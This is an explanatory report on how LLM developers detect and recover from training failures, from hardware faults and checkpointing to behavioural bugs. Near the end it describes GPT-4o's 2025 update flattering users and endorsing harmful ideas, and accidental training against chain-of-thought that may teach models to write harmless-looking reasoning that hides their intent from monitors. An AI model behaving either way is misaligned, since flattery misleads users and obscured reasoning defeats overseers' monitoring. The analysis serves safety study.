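*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that automates fault detection and recovery during training. It monitors for error messages, a fivefold rise in the loss or gradient norm, NaN values and a halt in network traffic. If a check points clearly to one machine, ByteRobust removes that machine at once. Otherwise it runs diagnostic tests. If every machine passes, it treats the fault as transient and restarts the job. If training fails again, it undoes recent changes to the training code.

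In 19 large training jobs, removing a machine after a simple check resolved 32.5% of failures, restarting resolved 22.7%, and undoing code changes resolved 9.2%. The successful restarts are the best evidence in these records that many interruptions are transient, such as a brief network link failure, but they do not prove it, because a restart may also appear to fix an intermittent defect.

For the failures that are hardest to resolve, 1.2% of the total, ByteRobust replays part of the job on small groups of machines. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. ByteRobust first forms six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 produces an error. It then forms new groups from every sixth machine, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 produces an error. Only machine 13 is in both groups. This works well if the error appears in every replay, but if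 a defective machine produces an error in only one replay out of ten, the chance of catching it both times is 1%.

ByteRobust takes longer to resolve a fault when its cause is harder to identify. It resolved GPU memory errors in 10 seconds on average, but NaN values took 71 minutes. A NaN can come from bad data, faulty code or a defective chip, so operators cannot tell from the symptom alone what to repair.

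When ByteDance's engineers restart training with new code, they sometimes go back a few more steps than necessary to compare losses. If the losses from the repeated steps match the earlier ones bit for bit, the new code has probably not changed the training calculation. This check is much stricter than seeing that the loss looks normal, but matching losses do not prove that every weight matches.

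### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints take time, while rare ones lose more work in a failure. Let *C* be the time that a checkpoint holds up training, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway between two checkpoints and so destroys *T*/2 of work, which costs a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The total,

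*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*),

is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*CM*).

John Young's 1974 approximation puts the best interval between checkpoints at √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × mean time between failures). Llama 3's training was unexpectedly interrupted every 186 minutes on average. If saving a checkpoint took one minute, the best interval would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would then each take about 5% of the time. Halving or doubling the interval would raise the total time lost only from about 10% to 13%.

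Larger clusters fail more often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational record of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Scaling Meta's failure rate up to that size gives almost the same figure.

| Time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 minutes | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
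| 30 minutes | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 26% |
| 186 minutes | 0.02 seconds | 21 seconds | 0.2% |
| 30 minutes | 0.02 seconds | 8 seconds | 0.5% |

The 0.02-second figure in the table comes from a test of ByteRobust on 16,384 GPUs with a 256-billion-parameter model. A common method that stops training until it has saved everything took 13 seconds. ByteRobust copies the data into the machines' main memory while the GPUs continue to work, so it can save a checkpoint at every step. The copying slowed training by just under 1%, more than the pauses alone would account for.

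The formula leaves out the time needed to restart. Wan and colleagues say restarting often takes more than 10 minutes for large models on 10,000 GPUs, which at Llama 3's failure rate would take up at least another 5% of the elapsed time. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, so each checkpoint probably delayed training by less than a minute.

Young's approximation also assumes that operators notice every failure immediately. If they don't notice a silent error for 1,000 steps, they can't use the latest checkpoint and need one saved before the error.

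### Replicas and spare machines

In a large training run, each copy of the model processes different data, but the machines average the gradients before every update, so all copies keep identical weights. When a machine fails, its replacement can load the current weights from a healthy copy without losing any progress.

The optimizer state is harder to replace than the weights. With Adam, it takes up about six times as much memory, so many systems divide it among the copies of the model and store each part only once. ByteRobust therefore sends a backup of each part to a second machine while the network between machines is idle.

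ByteRobust stores the backup on a machine in a different group from the original, because it sometimes removes a whole group at once and would otherwise lose both copies. If a job hangs and the fault lies somewhere in a group of eight machines, ByteRobust removes all eight, although usually only one or two are faulty. Partial recovery methods such as SCAR could reduce the loss further when no current copy survives.

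ByteRobust also keeps spare machines ready, with their software loaded and tested. It estimates each machine's daily failure rate from past records and keeps enough spares to replace every failed machine on 99% of days. For example, if each of 1,024 machines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, about one fails per day on average. Three spares would be enough on 98.0% of days and four on 99.6%, so the system would keep four.

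Wan and colleagues report that, with these methods, up to 97% of the elapsed time in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs went into productive training. This is strong evidence that developers can recover from crashes, but it doesn't measure the quality of the finished model.

Replicas of a model give little protection against silent errors. Suppose 1,000 replicas each calculate a gradient of 1 for some weight, but a defective GPU changes one of these gradients to 1,000. The average becomes about 2, and every replica makes the same wrong update. The replicas stay identical, so comparing their weights would not reveal the error.

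### Checkpoints that contain the error

Zheng and colleagues report that ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in six of them, at a different step each time. A bug in the code would normally cause a spike at the same step in every run, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually found a defective GPU.

A GPU that makes visible errors less often can do more damage before anyone finds it. Zheng and colleagues estimated this damage as a share of the computation for a full training run.

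| Share of steps with a visible error | Steps before it appears | Damaged checkpoints | Cost of retraining | Cost of finding the GPU by replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | At most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 1% | 100 | About 1 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | At least 1 | 1.5% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | At least 10 | 1.5% | 290% |

They describe the retraining costs as optimistic. In the last row, finding one GPU by the older replay method would take nearly as much computation as training three models.

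Their own system, SDCHunter, divides the copies of the model into two halves and gives both the same data. It compares fingerprints of the intermediate results wherever one group of layers passes its output to the next. If one copy differs from the rest, the system removes that copy's machines and resumes training from the latest verified checkpoint, all within an hour. Engineers then look for the faulty GPU while training continues on other machines.

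The comparison works only if healthy machines produce identical results, so ByteDance fixes the order of all calculations and messages, even in normal training. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.01%, and debugging took 70% less time. They also found that an ordinary stress test cannot replace repeating the original work, because many faulty GPUs fail only with particular operations and input values.

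SDCHunter detected all 40 confirmed defective GPUs in its evaluation, compared with 50% for Yi He's limits on the optimizer's averages and 25% for monitoring the loss and gradient norm. The test apparently used the same 40 GPUs that SDCHunter had found in production, so its perfect score partly reflects how the GPUs were selected. In a separate test with injected faults, SDCHunter detected 91%, compared with 33% for Yi He's method.

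The resumed run counts as state recovery only if the verified checkpoint is free of errors. Agreement between healthy replays is good evidence that the steps operators replayed are free of errors, but not that earlier steps are.

### Skipping data after a loss spike

Some developers have changed the training data used after a rollback instead of replacing hardware. When Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022, the loss spiked about 20 times. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur at that point.

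To test whether the skipped batches alone caused the spikes, the developers trained on them from a different checkpoint. No spike appeared, so they concluded that spikes came from certain data combined with a certain state of the weights. Their remedy returned the loss to normal, which is performance recovery, but it did not reproduce the run that would have happened without the spike, because the model never trained on the skipped data.

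After the second spike in ByteDance's ten runs, the next two runs were normal, although the engineers had not skipped any data and the defective GPU was still in the cluster. If they had skipped some data, those two runs would have seemed to confirm that the data were at fault. A successful retry is therefore weak evidence about the cause unless developers also repeat the original run several times.

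Large models can train with few loss spikes. Llama 3 405B did, and Meta never had to intervene to stop the run from diverging.

Meta itself disturbed the model by training it on longer texts. It raised the maximum length from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages. At each stage, it continued training until performance on short texts had fully recovered and the model could find facts hidden anywhere in a text of the new length. This recovery test is unusually explicit, but it measures only performance.

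### Mistakes that changed behaviour

The hardware can work perfectly and the loss can look healthy even when the training target is wrong. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described an early example from their work fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, to write text that human raters liked. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that people rated lowest. Raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that kind of text.

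The text remained fluent because the bug also reversed the sign of a second term meant to keep the model close to ordinary language. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that raters should be able to stop a run, much as workers at Toyota can stop an assembly line. Because this was an experiment, they could discard the model, correct the code and start again. They offered no separate proof of recovery.

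In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they expressed doubtful or harmful ideas. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said that this had probably weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

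OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. It restored the previous version, so the main evidence of recovery was that users again had a model with familiar behaviour. The rollback fixed the service but not the training method. OpenAI promised to test future models for flattery before release.

In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made its Claude models give worse answers for several weeks. The faults were in the systems that ran the models, not in the weights.

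| Fault | Start | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts, up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests in the worst hour | New routing rules, from 4 September |
| Wrong characters | 25 August | A misconfiguration sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | Return to the old configuration on 2 September |
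| Wrong choice of words | 25 August | A bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips sometimes excluded the most probable next token | Return to the old code on 4 and 12 September, then a more exact method |

The first of the three faults initially affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, and the faults' mixed symptoms confused the investigation. Users complained before Anthropic's own tests showed a clear problem. Anthropic said the tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model's ability to correct itself can therefore hide a fault that still harms some users. Anthropic described the causes it found, its corrections and its new tests as evidence of recovery, but gave no measurements of answer quality before and after.

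More recent errors involved the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before their answers. Developers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the program that assigns rewards also has access to the reasoning, training may teach the model to make its reasoning look good without improving its behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic for several errors of this kind in the post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

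The largest error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It went unnoticed for so long that it also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Another technical error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed this error in the system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, so it evidently knew about the error when it released Opus 4.6. Redwood Research mentions no retraining or rollback for any of the affected models.

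Proving recovery would be especially hard here, because developers would check partly by reading the model's reasoning, which the error makes less reliable. If the reasoning looks harmless afterwards, the model may be harmless or may only have learned to write harmless reasoning. The actual effect of the error is unknown. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but he doesn't think these accidents are the main cause.

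Redwood Research argues that developers could have found the larger error with a simple inspection. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has about a 0.02% chance of including none of them. If 0.01% are faulty, the same sample has a 1% chance of including at least one. Developers could search for rare errors automatically by changing only the model's reasoning in an episode and checking whether the reward changes.

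### What developers' reports leave out

Every count in these reports depends on what the developer looked for. Without Aegis, ByteDance would probably not have recorded the 15 incidents that had no visible symptoms. Aegis also missed a defective GPU, which engineers found later, because the error occurred in a part of the model that Aegis did not check. Companies also choose which runs and incidents to publish, so a developer that monitors closely and reports openly can look less reliable than one that does neither.

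Many reports also lack the numbers needed to calculate a rate. Google gives the share of steps it repeated for Gemini 2.5 but not the number of steps. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of openly available language models, says that hardware problems were the most common interruption and that staff had to resubmit the job each time. It also notes that developers have rarely published complete logbooks of their training runs.

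The hardware reports measure recovery by the time to restart, the share of productive time or whether the loss returns to normal. They do not test whether training through silent errors changes a model's behavior. Ma and colleagues tested this in controlled experiments, but only on multiple-choice questions.
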